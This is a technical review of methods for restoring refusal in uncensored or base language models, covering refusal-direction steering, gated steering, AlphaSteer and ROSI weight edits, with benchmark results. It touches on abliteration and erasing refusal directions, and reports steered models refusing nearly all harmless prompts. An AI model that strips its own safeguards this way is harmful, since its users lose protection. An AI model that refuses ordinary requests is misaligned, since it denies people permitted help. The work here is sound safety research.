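But the direction contains no information about harm, and the steered models refused nearly everything, including 91.8% of harmless prompts for Hermes 2 Pro and 98.6% for NeuralDaredevil. Lee and colleagues therefore added the refusal vector only when a second vector, measured from harmful and harmless prompts, indicated that the request was harmful. Refusals of harmful prompts then fell to 83.3% in both models, and refusals of harmless ones to 3.0% or less.

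A vector measured on refusal phrases might encode only the phrases. This seems to matter less than one might expect, because a model that has started to apologise tends to go on refusing, as the base model Olmo 3 7B did. It is reasonable to guess that the vector Lee and colleagues used would work on a base model, but they did not steer one.

Chua and colleagues built a similar contrast from harmful prompts, comparing the first 32 tokens of a refusal with the first 32 tokens of a harmful answer to the same prompt. They obtained the harmful answers by erasing the model's refusal direction. An unsafe model would produce such answers without this step, but the experimenter would have to write the refusals or take them from a safer model. Chua and colleagues used their direction for analysis and fine-tuning, not steering.

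### Whether a direction transfers between models

Borrowing a direction from a sibling model assumes that it means the same thing in both models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* provides the main evidence against this. It compares refusal directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's safety-trained Instruct model, and a model given only supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers). The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. The paper also reports how often each version refused 100 harmless prompts when steered with another version's direction. Without steering, every version refused 1% or fewer.

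| Direction from | Added to | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 59% |
| Base | SFT | 85% |
| SFT | SFT | 100% |
| Base | Instruct | 8% |
| SFT | Instruct | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. The pattern was weaker in other model families. Qwen 1.5 0.5B's chat model refused 27% of harmless prompts with the base direction and 68% with its own direction, while Gemma 2 9B's refused 9% and 75%. The researchers concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that directions transfer poorly from base models to post-trained ones.

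A repair takes a refusal direction from the safety-trained model and adds it to the base model, or to a model tuned from the base model. The evidence for this backward transfer is better than for transfer from the base model to the safety-trained one, which a repair doesn't need because the safety-trained model already refuses. The paper itself recommends backward transfer as a low-compute way to give base models the ability to refuse, citing Kissane and colleagues. The method also succeeded with Wang and colleagues' specialist models.

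Transfer could plausibly work from the trained model to the base model but not the other way. Training may strengthen a route to refusal that was already present but weak in the base model, so the trained model's direction would still affect the base model. Training may also teach the model to ignore some of the cues that used to set off its clumsier refusals, in which case the base model's direction would no longer affect it. This is conjecture, but it fits the results for Gemma and Llama.

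The transfer from the SFT model to the Instruct model deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because repairing an uncensored model also means moving a direction between separate fine-tunes of the same base. The SFT model was trained on another developer's public dataset, Tulu 3, and was not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. Its direction still made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. The transfer was imperfect, since erasing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while erasing the SFT model's direction cut them only to 36%. An uncensored model is also a less promising recipient than the Instruct model, which already had all the mechanisms needed for refusing.

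### Why the results conflict

Kissane and colleagues' base models and one Dolphin model yielded a useful refusal direction from their own activations, but Wang and colleagues' specialist models and the other three Dolphin models did not. No experiment has isolated the reason, so the explanation below is conjecture.

A model may need to refuse often enough for the average over harmful prompts to contain refusal. This explanation fits the base models, which refused about half of the time, but it fits the Dolphin results less well. The Llama-based 8B model and the Mistral-based 24B model began with nearly the same harm refusal rate, 65.8% and 64.4%, but steering each model with its own direction raised the 8B model's rate to 88.9% and lowered the 24B model's to 47.8%. The starting rates include vague and useless answers, so the 8B model may have been refusing outright much more often than the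 24B model.

The kind of training could matter more than the refusal rate. A base model hasn't been trained specifically to handle harmful requests, whereas an uncensored model may have seen many examples of harmful requests followed by willing answers. In an uncensored model, harmful prompts might therefore activate a readiness to comply, and the harmful-minus-harmless vector would then point slightly away from refusal, say at (3, −1). That would explain why adding the vector made three Dolphin models less safe. It could also explain why Wang and colleagues saw attack success fall when they subtracted their models' own vectors. However, those models hadn't been deliberately uncensored, and their vague answers suggest that subtraction mostly disrupted the models.

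Some of the conflict may come from the measurements. Kissane and colleagues' phrase matching could count an "incompetent" refusal as a success, while Wang and colleagues' judge looked for harmful content. The steering strength also differed. Kissane and colleagues tuned it, while *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* added each direction at its original length, and a base model's direction might be too short to have much effect on the Instruct model. Length can't explain everything, because erasing a direction doesn't depend on its length. After the base direction was erased, Llama's Instruct model still refused 95% of harmful prompts and Gemma's refused 87%. For Qwen's chat model, erasing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, so the base direction had kept much of its role there, even though adding it had a modest effect.

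A result from a single model suggests that where a refusal direction is used can matter as much as where it comes from. Yi 6B Chat refused 81.3% of harmful requests in English but only 34.6% of the same requests in Arabic. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured one direction from English prompts and another from Arabic ones. The Arabic direction raised the refusal rate on English requests to 100%. On Arabic requests, it raised the rate to only 50.9%, while the English direction raised it to 77.8%. Frequent refusal making for a better direction could explain the gap on Arabic requests, but the result on English requests shows that the Arabic direction wasn't a bad one. The model seems to have been less able to act on it in Arabic.

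### Choosing a source

An aligned sibling with the same hidden size, when one exists, is the best first choice for obtaining a refusal direction. This approach has the strongest results and doesn't require the unsafe model to refuse. Most developers of open base models also release a chat version, so a sibling is usually available for a base model and anything tuned from it. The experimenter should confirm that the sibling refuses the kinds of request that matter for the repaired model, and should use the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same template for both models.

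For an uncensored model without a suitable sibling, the natural alternative is an elicitation prompt, if the prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so such a prompt is less likely to work on them. If a base model already refuses a fair share of harmful requests, its refused-minus-answered direction is worth trying, unless the refusals are mostly claims of ignorance. If it rarely refuses, written openings are the better option, but the repair will then also need a gate.

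The experiments above used different models, different measures and different ways of adding the vector, so they give only a rough ranking. Collecting a direction takes little work, so it is practical to try two or three sources and compare them. In the safety-trained Qwen 2.5 3B, Abu Shairah and colleagues found that a single pair of prompts produced a direction that raised the harm refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%, and that using up to 100 pairs added little. A model with a fainter refusal signal will probably need more pairs, but recording activations for a few hundred prompts is still a small job.

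*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) requires a candidate direction to have the two effects found in 2024. Adding the direction should cause refusal, even of harmless prompts, and erasing it should stop refusal. An unsafe model has too few refusals for the second test, so the experimenter has to run that test on the sibling, or on the unsafe model with the elicitation prompt in place. The second test is worth running because a harmfulness direction can pass the first.

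Refusals might also rise because adding any large vector to the activations disturbs the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) controls for this by also steering with random vectors. If a random vector of the same length produces nearly as many refusals as the candidate, the candidate's direction is not causing the increase.

If a sibling model's refusal direction is available, cosine similarity to it is a quick way to screen candidates. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for unrelated traits changed a model's resistance to attack according to how closely they aligned with its refusal direction. One vector, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, pointed the same way as refusal and sharply increased over-refusal. A vector's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. Candidates with low similarity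 are still worth testing, because Llama 3.1 8B's base direction was unlike the trained models' directions, yet it made the base model refuse 59% of harmless prompts.

If every candidate fails, the unsafe model's own harmfulness direction can still be useful. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version of their method that uses this direction to detect harmful requests and then returns a fixed refusal message. This version doesn't need a refusal direction, but the user gets no explanation specific to the request.

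## Adding the direction: layers, strength, gates and permanent weight edits

To use the steering formula h' = h + αv, the experimenter must choose the layers at which to add the refusal direction, the strength α, and the prompts to steer. No theory determines these choices, and most published settings came from short searches.

### Which layers

The simplest choice is to add the direction at a single layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* computes a difference in means at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then keeps the vector that works best. The best layers were 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Qwen 3 8B, all roughly halfway through the model.

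Wang and colleagues instead steered a block of layers, 12 to 23 in 7B models and 16 to 31 in 13B models. Each layer received the vector measured at the same layer of the aligned sibling. They chose layers where both the unsafe model and its sibling accurately distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also used one vector per layer, at similar depths. In the uncensored model NeuralDaredevil, which has 32 layers, they steered layers 15 to 31.

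Adding the vector in the middle layers may work better because a vector added near the end has few layers left to turn it into a refusal. A vector added near the start also has drawbacks, since it passes through many layers that might cancel it and enters before the model has formed a representation of what the request is about.

Steering several layers also increases the total push, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Wang and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used α = 4, so a token receives a push of length 4 at layer 12 and at each of the next 11 layers. If all 12 vectors pointed the same way and nothing cancelled them, the total would reach 48. The real total is smaller because the vectors differ from layer to layer, but a strength of 4 is still a much larger intervention at 12 layers than at one.

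Abu Shairah and colleagues applied their permanent weight edit to different numbers of layers in two safety-trained models, Yi 6B Chat and Qwen 2.5 3B. Editing only the layer that supplied the direction gave a modest improvement. Widening the block around that layer raised the harm refusal rate until the block covered about 30% to 40% of the model, where the rate levelled off. Randomly chosen layers showed a similar trend, with much less consistent results. Since steering a single layer was enough in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the most likely explanation is that many layers are needed only when the push is small.

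### How strong

The push must be strong enough to change the model's output but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. Wang and colleagues chose α = 4 after a preliminary experiment on about 40 harmful prompts, and wrote that they had made little effort to find the best value. Those prompts came from their harmful test set, so tuning and testing overlapped. The overlap is very unlikely to have changed the result, since the set had more than 400 other prompts and the attack success rate was 0.0%, but a less effective repair would need separate tuning prompts.

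Tuning the strength on harmful prompts alone made sense for Wang and colleagues because their method does not steer prompts that look harmless. Without that protection it would be a mistake, because more refusal always looks better on harmful prompts. The search would move towards ever larger strengths, and the over-refusal would appear only later. It is safer to raise the strength until refusals of harmful tuning prompts level off, while counting refusals of harmless prompts and reading some of the answers for coherence.

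A strength that works well for one model may be far from right for another. Lee and colleagues searched by hand and settled on 1.1 for Zephyr, 1.5 for NeuralDaredevil, 4 for the smaller of two Qwen models, 14 for the larger one and 26 for Danube 3 Chat. These values probably differ partly because activations are longer in some models than in others. An added vector of length 4 is large relative to an activation of length 10 but tiny relative to one of length 400. Reporting the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer would make settings easier to compare.

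Among the models that seldom refused, Danube 3 Chat had the highest steering strength but gained the least. That suggests a higher strength can't always make up for a poor direction or for later layers that respond weakly to it.

### Which tokens

Wang and colleagues added their vectors at every token position, as in the 2026 study, while Lee and colleagues applied theirs as the model generated its answer.

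Applying the vector throughout the answer guards against the model apologising and then complying, because it steers every new token as strongly as the first. But if a harmless request triggers the vector by mistake, the vector stays on until the answer ends, and the model has no chance to recover.

### What the vector does inside the model

*What Drives Representation Steering?* traced how an added refusal vector changes the output. The attention part of each layer consists of many units called heads. Each head computes scores, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and values, which are the information it copies from those tokens. A refusal vector could change the scores, so that the model attends more to the dangerous words in a request, or it could change the values, and therefore what the heads copy.

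To separate these, the researchers ran each model twice for every new token. They saved the attention scores from the first, unsteered run and reused them in the second, steered run, so the vector could not affect the scores. They repeated the experiment with the values. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct effect on the values or on the MLPs, leaving any indirect effects through earlier layers. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts the steered model answered. A low number means steering still caused refusal.

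| Effect of steering that the researchers blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All changes to attention scores | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| All changes to attention values | 57 | 99 | 49 |
| Direct effect on attention values | 35 | 89 | 19 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29 | 53 | 62 |

Freezing the attention scores hardly changed the effect of steering. Freezing the values stopped steering almost completely in Llama and for about half of the prompts in the other two models. The MLPs also account for a good part of the effect, though the study examined them less closely. Steering therefore seems mostly to change what later heads and MLPs add to the residual stream, and to do little to redirect the model's attention within the request.

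The researchers also calculated what an individual attention head adds in direct response to the vector. A head multiplies its input by a fixed set of weights, so the vector's direct contribution to the head's output has the same direction for every prompt and varies only in length. The researchers then identified the words these contributions would make more likely. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, they included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even when the same analysis of the steering vector itself produced nothing meaningful.

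Between 8% and 11% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. In two of the models, the researchers also compared the difference in means with vectors trained by two other methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections when added at the same layer. This is another reason not to reject a candidate direction just because it differs from a sibling's.

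All three models had safety training, so the study shows which parts of a model turn the vector into a refusal when those parts work. It also suggests testing an unsafe model by comparing what its heads write in response to the vector with what its sibling's heads write, which can be computed from the vector and the models' weights alone. If the sibling's heads turn the vector into words about prohibition and the unsafe model's heads don't, the unsafe model's later layers may be unable to use the vector.

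The result also helps explain why plain steering makes a model refuse harmless requests. The vector's direct effect hardly depends on the prompt, so any distinction between harmful and harmless requests has to come from the model's own response to the request or from a separate check.

### Steering only when the prompt looks harmful

A gate is such a check. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the unsafe model's own harmful-minus-harmless vector s, scaled to length 1, and from a, the activation at the last token of the prompt. The gate g is

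g = 1 if a·s + b > 0, and g = 0 otherwise

The dot product a·s is the prompt's projection on s, which measures how far the activation extends in the direction the model associates with harm. The number b sets the boundary. The steering step then becomes

h' = h + α·g·θ

where θ is the refusal vector from the aligned sibling. When g is 0, the activations stay exactly as they were. Each layer can have its own gate, but the researchers note that the most accurate one can serve for all of them.

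They set b to minus the average projection of the prompts used to measure s. Suppose the harmful prompts have an average projection of 6 and the harmless ones 2. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 4, so b = −4. The model is steered on a new prompt with a projection of 5, because 5 − 4 = 1 is positive, but not on one with a projection of 3.5, which gives −0.5.

Raising b makes the gate steer more prompts. With b = −3, it would also steer the prompt at 3.5. The same thing would happen by accident if the experimenter used three harmless prompts for every harmful one, since the average would fall to (6 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers. Even then, the midpoint is a good boundary only if the projections of the two groups spread out by similar amounts. If harmless projections range widely, as they might for a medical model that receives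 many questions about poisons and overdoses, the gate will steer many harmless prompts. In practice, the three specialist models kept the same accuracy in their own fields, so the gate can't often have opened on ordinary finance, medicine or mathematics questions.

### A gate based on angle

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering, uses a gate that compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. Alongside the refusal vector, the method uses a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt. At one chosen layer, it projects the activation h onto c, which gives the part of h that lies along c, and then takes the cosine similarity between h and that projection. Steering begins if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold.

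If h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection of h onto c is (3, 0), which has length 3, and their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Doubling h to (6, 8) doubles the projection that Wang and colleagues use from 3 to 6 but leaves the similarity at 0.6. An angle-based gate is therefore less likely to open just because a prompt produces unusually long activations.

It also has an odd property, which follows from the formula. An activation of (−3, 4) has the projection (−3, 0) and again a similarity of 0.6. The number measures how much of the activation lies along the line through c, in either direction. Harmful prompts may therefore score higher or lower than harmless ones, and the experimenter has to find out which. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. In Zephyr, it opened when the similarity at layer 2 was above 0.558. (In practice, Lee and colleagues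 also apply a function that limits large values in the projection, which changes the exact numbers.)

To measure the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and used principal component analysis, as they had for the refusal vector. A program then tried combinations of layer, threshold and side of the threshold, and kept the one with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

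The program searched only the first half of the layers, and in every model the layer it chose for the check came before the first steered layer, so the result is ready by the time steering starts. The method runs the check once, on the prompt. If the check classifies a request as harmless, the method does not steer the model, whatever the model goes on to write.

Adding this gate lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from at least 98% to 83.3% in both Hermes 2 Pro and NeuralDaredevil, because the gate missed some of those prompts. If steering works as well on the prompts the gate catches as on the whole set, the gate missed at least 15% of them in each model. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the models would have refused some of the missed prompts even without steering.

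The gate can also open on the wrong prompts. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three safety-trained models, and they failed every mathematics problem. The paper attributes this to the gate classifying the problems as malicious. Lee and colleagues had set their thresholds using Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples. Competition mathematics problems look quite different from those, and a boundary drawn between two kinds of prompt can put a third kind on either side. The harmless examples should therefore include the kinds of prompts the repaired model will receive in use.

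### When the model does not recognise harm

Both gates use the unsafe model's own activations, so they can work only if the model already represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Borrowing a refusal vector from a sibling model doesn't remove this requirement, because the vector can make the unsafe model refuse, but that model's activations still determine when the vector is applied.

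The evidence on whether unsafe models meet the requirement is mixed. The gates worked reasonably well on specialist models tuned from Llama 2 and on the abliterated NeuralDaredevil. But in Abu Shairah and colleagues' plot of the Qwen-based Dolphin model, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily unless an elicitation prompt was used. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so a gate might still detect a difference that the plot doesn't show. One possible remedy is to run the check with the elicitation prompt and then generate the answer without it, but this would mean processing every request twice.

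A specialist model need not rely on recognizing harm. Lee and colleagues measured condition vectors for individual topics, such as health advice and legal opinions, and showed that reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one topic. The model also refused four kinds of request that had not been used to measure the vectors, including gambling and malware. The method worked better for topics that differed strongly from the rest. In one test, a model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

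A medical model repaired this way would need to recognise medical questions, which its training prepared it to do. It would refuse requests for malware as off-topic, without having to identify them as harmful. But it would still answer a harmful medical question, so the topic gate would probably need to be combined with a harm gate. Lee and colleagues' method allows this, since several conditions can trigger the same refusal vector.

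### Learning how much to steer

A gate switches the whole vector on or off, so a small error near the boundary produces either a full push or none. Sheng and colleagues replaced the switch with a learned matrix Δ, a grid of numbers that turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. Δh is meant to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal direction r for malicious ones.

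The method first collects activations from about 14,000 benign prompts and finds directions in which they have almost no component. It then builds a projection P that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. Finally, it fits a matrix that maps this part of malicious activations to r. The fit is a linear regression with a penalty on large matrix entries, so an exact formula gives the matrix without iterative training.

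Suppose that benign activations always have zero as their second number, as in (2, 0) and (5, 0), and that a typical malicious prompt gives (2, 3). P discards the first number, leaving (0, 0) for the benign prompts and (0, 3) for the malicious one. If r = (1, 2), the fitted matrix multiplies the second number by (1/3, 2/3). The steering vectors are then:

| Activation h | Steering vector Δh |
|---|---|
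| (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| (2, −3) | (−1, −2) |

The second row shows the advantage over a gate, since a borderline prompt gets half the push. The last row shows a risk of using a linear map, which pushes a prompt away from refusal if it differs from benign prompts in the opposite direction to the malicious examples.

In a real model, benign prompts are varied enough that their activations have some component in all or nearly all directions. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest benign components as if those components were zero. Because they are not exactly zero, the matrix still changes benign activations slightly. Keeping fewer directions would protect benign prompts better but leave less information for recognising malicious ones.

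The choice of benign prompts matters here as much as it does for a gate. Sheng and colleagues included 900 mathematics problems from a training set related to one of their tests, which gave their method an advantage over the gate on mathematics. The method is not guaranteed to preserve the model's responses to prompts unlike any in the benign collection.

The method also takes more computation than adding a fixed vector. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, adding a vector takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer, while applying the matrix takes almost 17 million multiplications. Sheng and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible compared with what the model already does.

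They developed and tested the method only on safety-trained models, so its use as a repair remains untested. It needs two things that may be hard to get from an unsafe model. The first is a refusal direction, which they found by comparing malicious prompts that the model refused with ones it answered. An uncensored model may refuse too few for this comparison, but a direction from a sibling model could be used instead, because the regression accepts any r. The second is a separation between the model's own activations on benign and malicious prompts, which a sibling can't supply. If malicious prompts in the example gave (2, 0), as benign ones do, no matrix could send them to (1, 2) while sending benign ones to zero.

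### Writing the direction into the weights

All of these methods need software that changes activations while the model runs. Abu Shairah and colleagues instead use ROSI, which edits the model's weights once. The edited model then runs without special software.

The edit applies to the matrices that write to the residual stream, chiefly the last matrix of each attention part and of each MLP. If x is the input to such a matrix W, the layer adds the output y = Wx to the stream. ROSI replaces W with

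W' = W + α s wᵀ

where s is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and w is the average of the rows of W. The term s wᵀ is a matrix in which every column is a multiple of s. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, which gives Rank-One Safety Injection its name. Whatever the input, the change to the output can only point along s or directly against it.

The researchers describe the edit as adding a small, consistent push towards refusal. Their formula can be worked through to see how consistent the push is. Applying the new matrix to x gives

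W'x = Wx + α s (w·x)

Each number in the output y is the dot product of one row of W with x. Since w is the average of the rows, w·x is the average of those dot products, which is simply the average of the numbers in y. So

W'x = y + α × (average of the numbers in y) × s

Suppose a layer's output is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3), with α = 2 and s = (0, 0, 1). The average of the output's entries is 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the edit adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 along s, and the new output is (0.4, −0.1, 0.7). If another input produces the output (−0.4, 0.1, −0.3), the average is −0.2 and the new output is (−0.4, 0.1, −0.7), so the same edit pushes the model away from refusal.

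The published formula implies that the push varies with the input and can change sign, and nothing in the formula ties the sign to whether the request is harmful. The experiments did not measure this. The edit raised refusals in every safety-trained model and, with an elicitation prompt, in every Dolphin model, so the pushes in the right direction must have outweighed the others. Perhaps the average output of most layers keeps the same sign from prompt to prompt. Layers with the opposite sign might also explain why results varied so much when the researchers edited random layers, though other differences between layers could too. An experimenter can check the signs by recording each matrix's average output on a few hundred prompts before making the edit. A layer whose average is usually negative could be left out or given a negative α.

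The formula also shows that although ROSI resembles abliteration, it is not the exact reverse. Abliteration replaces W with W − s sᵀW, which removes whatever part of the output lies along s. In the example, it would turn (0.4, −0.1, 0.3) into (0.4, −0.1, 0). The amount it removes depends on how much refusal signal is in the layer's output, while the amount ROSI adds depends on the average of all the numbers in the output, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal. This could be an advantage in an uncensored model, where a method that only amplified the existing refusal signal would have little to amplify.

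A simpler edit can give every input the same push. Many layers can take a bias, a fixed vector added to their output, which could be set to αs. This would amount to ordinary steering at every token, stored in the model file, so harmless requests would again be pushed as much as harmful ones.

ROSI has no gate either, yet the edited Dolphin models still answered almost all harmless instructions. This may be because a small push toward refusal affects only requests that the model was already close to refusing. If so, raising α would eventually produce the same over-refusal as constant steering.

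The choice between a permanent edit and a gate depends partly on who will run the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can install a gate, adjust its boundary as complaints arrive and switch it off if it misfires. Someone who publishes a repaired model for others to download can't count on them to run the extra software a gate needs, so the repair has to be in the weights. Edited weights are harder to adjust after release, and they give no protection against a user who runs the original model instead.

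## Testing on harmful requests unlike those used to derive the direction

A repair built from a few dozen prompts has to work on requests the experimenter never collected. A good result is stronger evidence of this when the test requests are less like the original prompts. In a gated repair, the refusal direction and the gate each need testing on unfamiliar requests, because they often come from different prompts.

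### New requests from the same collection

The easiest test uses other requests from the same collection. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues used 64 of them to measure their vectors and tested the repair on the other 456. Attack success on those 456 fell from over 30% to 0.0% in all three specialist models. Since none of the 456 requests succeeded, the true success rate for requests of this kind is probably below 0.7%.

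AdvBench's requests are all short commands, while the harmless prompts used to derive the vectors were questions. The gate could therefore do well on the remaining requests partly by detecting commands, and this test can't rule that out.

### More categories of harm, and images

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested on 550 requests covering 11 categories of harm. They used 50 harmful prompts to derive each direction, which would be fewer than five per category even if spread evenly. The edit still made all four Dolphin models safer when its direction came from an elicitation prompt.

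Adding images is a bigger change, because the original prompts contained only text. LLaVA converts an image into vectors that pass through the same layers as its text tokens, so a direction measured in a text-only model can be added to its activations. Wang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests that require both an image and text, covering ten kinds of malicious intent, including theft, fraud and self-harm. One is a question about how to steal a cat from the scene in the picture without being discovered. Before steering, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA both had high attack success rates. Steered LLaVA refused all 100 requests. The answers were judged by GPT-4V, which had matched human labels on all 40 answers in a check. Since some of the requests are questions, the gate must respond to more than commands.

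However, one published answer suggests that the steered LLaVA may refuse regardless of what the picture shows. When asked how to teach young children to use the objects in a picture, the unsteered model talked about a toy gun. The steered model refused, saying it would be unethical to give guidance on "objects in pictures", and never mentioned a gun. The test set contained no harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the steered model would also refuse if the picture showed a harmless object such as a spoon.

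### When the gate already knows the categories

Lee and colleagues' test was much harder for the refusal vector than for the gate. They derived the refusal vector from written openings, without using any harmful requests. The harmful prompts they used for the gate were variations on Sorry-Bench, a collection with 45 categories of harm. A language model wrote these variations, with instructions to keep the type of harm the same and the sentence format similar. The test used 450 new harmful prompts from the same 45 categories and 500 new harmless instructions from Alpaca.

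| Model | Prompts | Refused without steering | Refused with constant steering | Refused with gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| OLMo SFT | Harmful | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% |
| | Harmless | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| NeuralDaredevil | Harmful | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

Under constant steering, the models reliably refused unfamiliar harmful requests, but they also refused nearly all the harmless ones, so this result proves little. The gated results are more informative, and they depend on whether the gate detects the new requests.

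The three models were also trained differently. Nous Research made Hermes 2 Pro by fine-tuning the Llama 3 8B base model on instructions and conversations, with no separate safety stage. Its data included a million real conversations with chatbots, some of which may contain refusals. OLMo SFT also had only supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues don't describe its data, but the model's refusal rate of 53.1% suggests that it had learned to refuse. NeuralDaredevil's maker merged several Llama 3 models, removed their refusals by abliteration and then trained the result to recover lost performance. Hermes 2 Pro is therefore the closest of the three to a model that was never taught to refuse.

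On the same prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 76.2% of harmful requests and Llama 2 13B Chat refused 88.4%, so the gated models look about as safe as these two, which had full safety training. But the comparison favours the gated models, because the gate learned Sorry-Bench's definition of harm, while Meta trained its models on its own definition. Sorry-Bench counts some fairly mild requests as harmful, including one for insults to use on a mother-in-law.

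The scoring method can also overcount refusals. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases. The list included "illegal", "violence" and "language model", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an unsteered model opens with "As an AI language model", declines to name a political candidate, and then gives steps for building a fake news site about one. Lee and colleagues' method would count that as a refusal. The same method scored the unsteered models, so the large increases in refusal rates are more trustworthy than the final rates.

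Collecting more prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't improve the gate much. Lee and colleagues found that its performance soon levelled off as they added examples. An experimenter who expects unfamiliar requests would do better to add new categories of request and new phrasings.

### Five collections and a weak result

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on five collections of harmful questions. The paper's "base models", Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, had already been trained as assistants, so they aren't base models in the sense used here. Its three specialist models, two for mathematics and one for code, are more relevant to a repair. Before any repair, they gave harmful answers to between 57% and 92% of AdvBench requests.

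The researchers took about 30 harmful questions from one collection, NicheHazardQA, and made two versions of each, one followed by a harmful answer and the other by a safe one. They used the main direction of difference between the two versions as the steering vector. They added it to the activations at every layer and token, then rescaled each activation to its original length. The table gives attack success rates before and after steering alone.

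| Test collection | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.6% → 79.6% | 56.7% → 49.8% | 92.2% → 88.1% |
| DangerousQA | 76.5% → 79.0% | 27.0% → 8.5% | 82.0% → 79.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 63.0% → 68.3% | 42.2% → 36.8% | 66.0% → 61.3% |
| NicheHazardQA | 62.3% → 64.3% | 46.5% → 44.7% | 66.2% → 64.4% |
| HEx-PHI | 77.3% → 75.2% | 64.2% → 46.4% | 81.2% → 78.8% |

Steering helped LlamaMath on some of the five collections, barely changed EvolCodeAlpaca, and made WizardMath slightly worse on three. Unfamiliar requests can't be the main reason for these mixed results, because the questions used to derive the vector came from NicheHazardQA, and the results there were no better than elsewhere.

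A poor direction or too little steering strength seems more likely. The vector came from the unsafe model's own activations, whereas Wang and colleagues succeeded with vectors from a safety-trained sibling. Hazra and colleagues also did not search for the best strength. Their full method adds an edit to the weights. They fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful answers, find the weights that changed most, and subtract those changes from the model under repair. The edit accounted for most of the improvement, reducing attack success on AdvBench to 51.4% for WizardMath, 20.0% for LlamaMath and 62.1% for EvolCodeAlpaca. Adding steering reduced it further, to 37.7%, 15.6% and 51.5%.

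### Does each kind of harm need its own direction?

If refusing hate speech and refusing bomb-making requests depended on unrelated directions, a vector measured from one might have no effect on the other. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) measured a separate vector for each category of harm. They steered Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, though they call the second an instruct model and link to the base model's weights. They aimed for safe answers that stayed on topic rather than refusals.

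In Llama 3 8B, steering reduced unsafe answers from starting rates of 80% to 92.5% to 0% in all three categories tested. But the answers also became less coherent. For hate and violence, the coherence score fell from 2.97 to 1.87 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, so some answers may have been rated safe only because the text was damaged. In Llama 2 7B, unsafe answers fell only to between 55% and 65%.

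These vectors came from contrasting each category's harmful prompts with harmless prompts on similar topics. When Ghosh and colleagues used general Alpaca instructions as the harmless set instead, unsafe answers in Llama 2 7B fell to 0% in two of the three categories, and Llama 3 8B kept more of its coherence. The harmless prompts evidently didn't need to match the category. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the harmful prompts need to match, because each vector was tested on requests from its own category. The prompts used to derive and test the vectors also came from the same collection, and the figures are the best results from several settings.

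*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), the study of 11 refusal directions, provides more direct evidence. Within Sorry-Bench, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and the direction for unqualified professional advice had similarities of 0.75 and 0.80 to those two. The low similarities mostly involved other reasons for refusing. For example, a general safety direction from another collection, WildGuardMix, had a similarity of only 0.13 to the direction for incomplete requests.

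The WildGuardMix direction had a similarity of 0.73 to the Sorry-Bench direction for crime, so two kinds of harm from the same collection gave more similar directions than two samples of harmful requests from different collections. The way a collection's prompts are written may affect the direction as much as the category of harm does, which is another reason to mix collections when measuring a direction.

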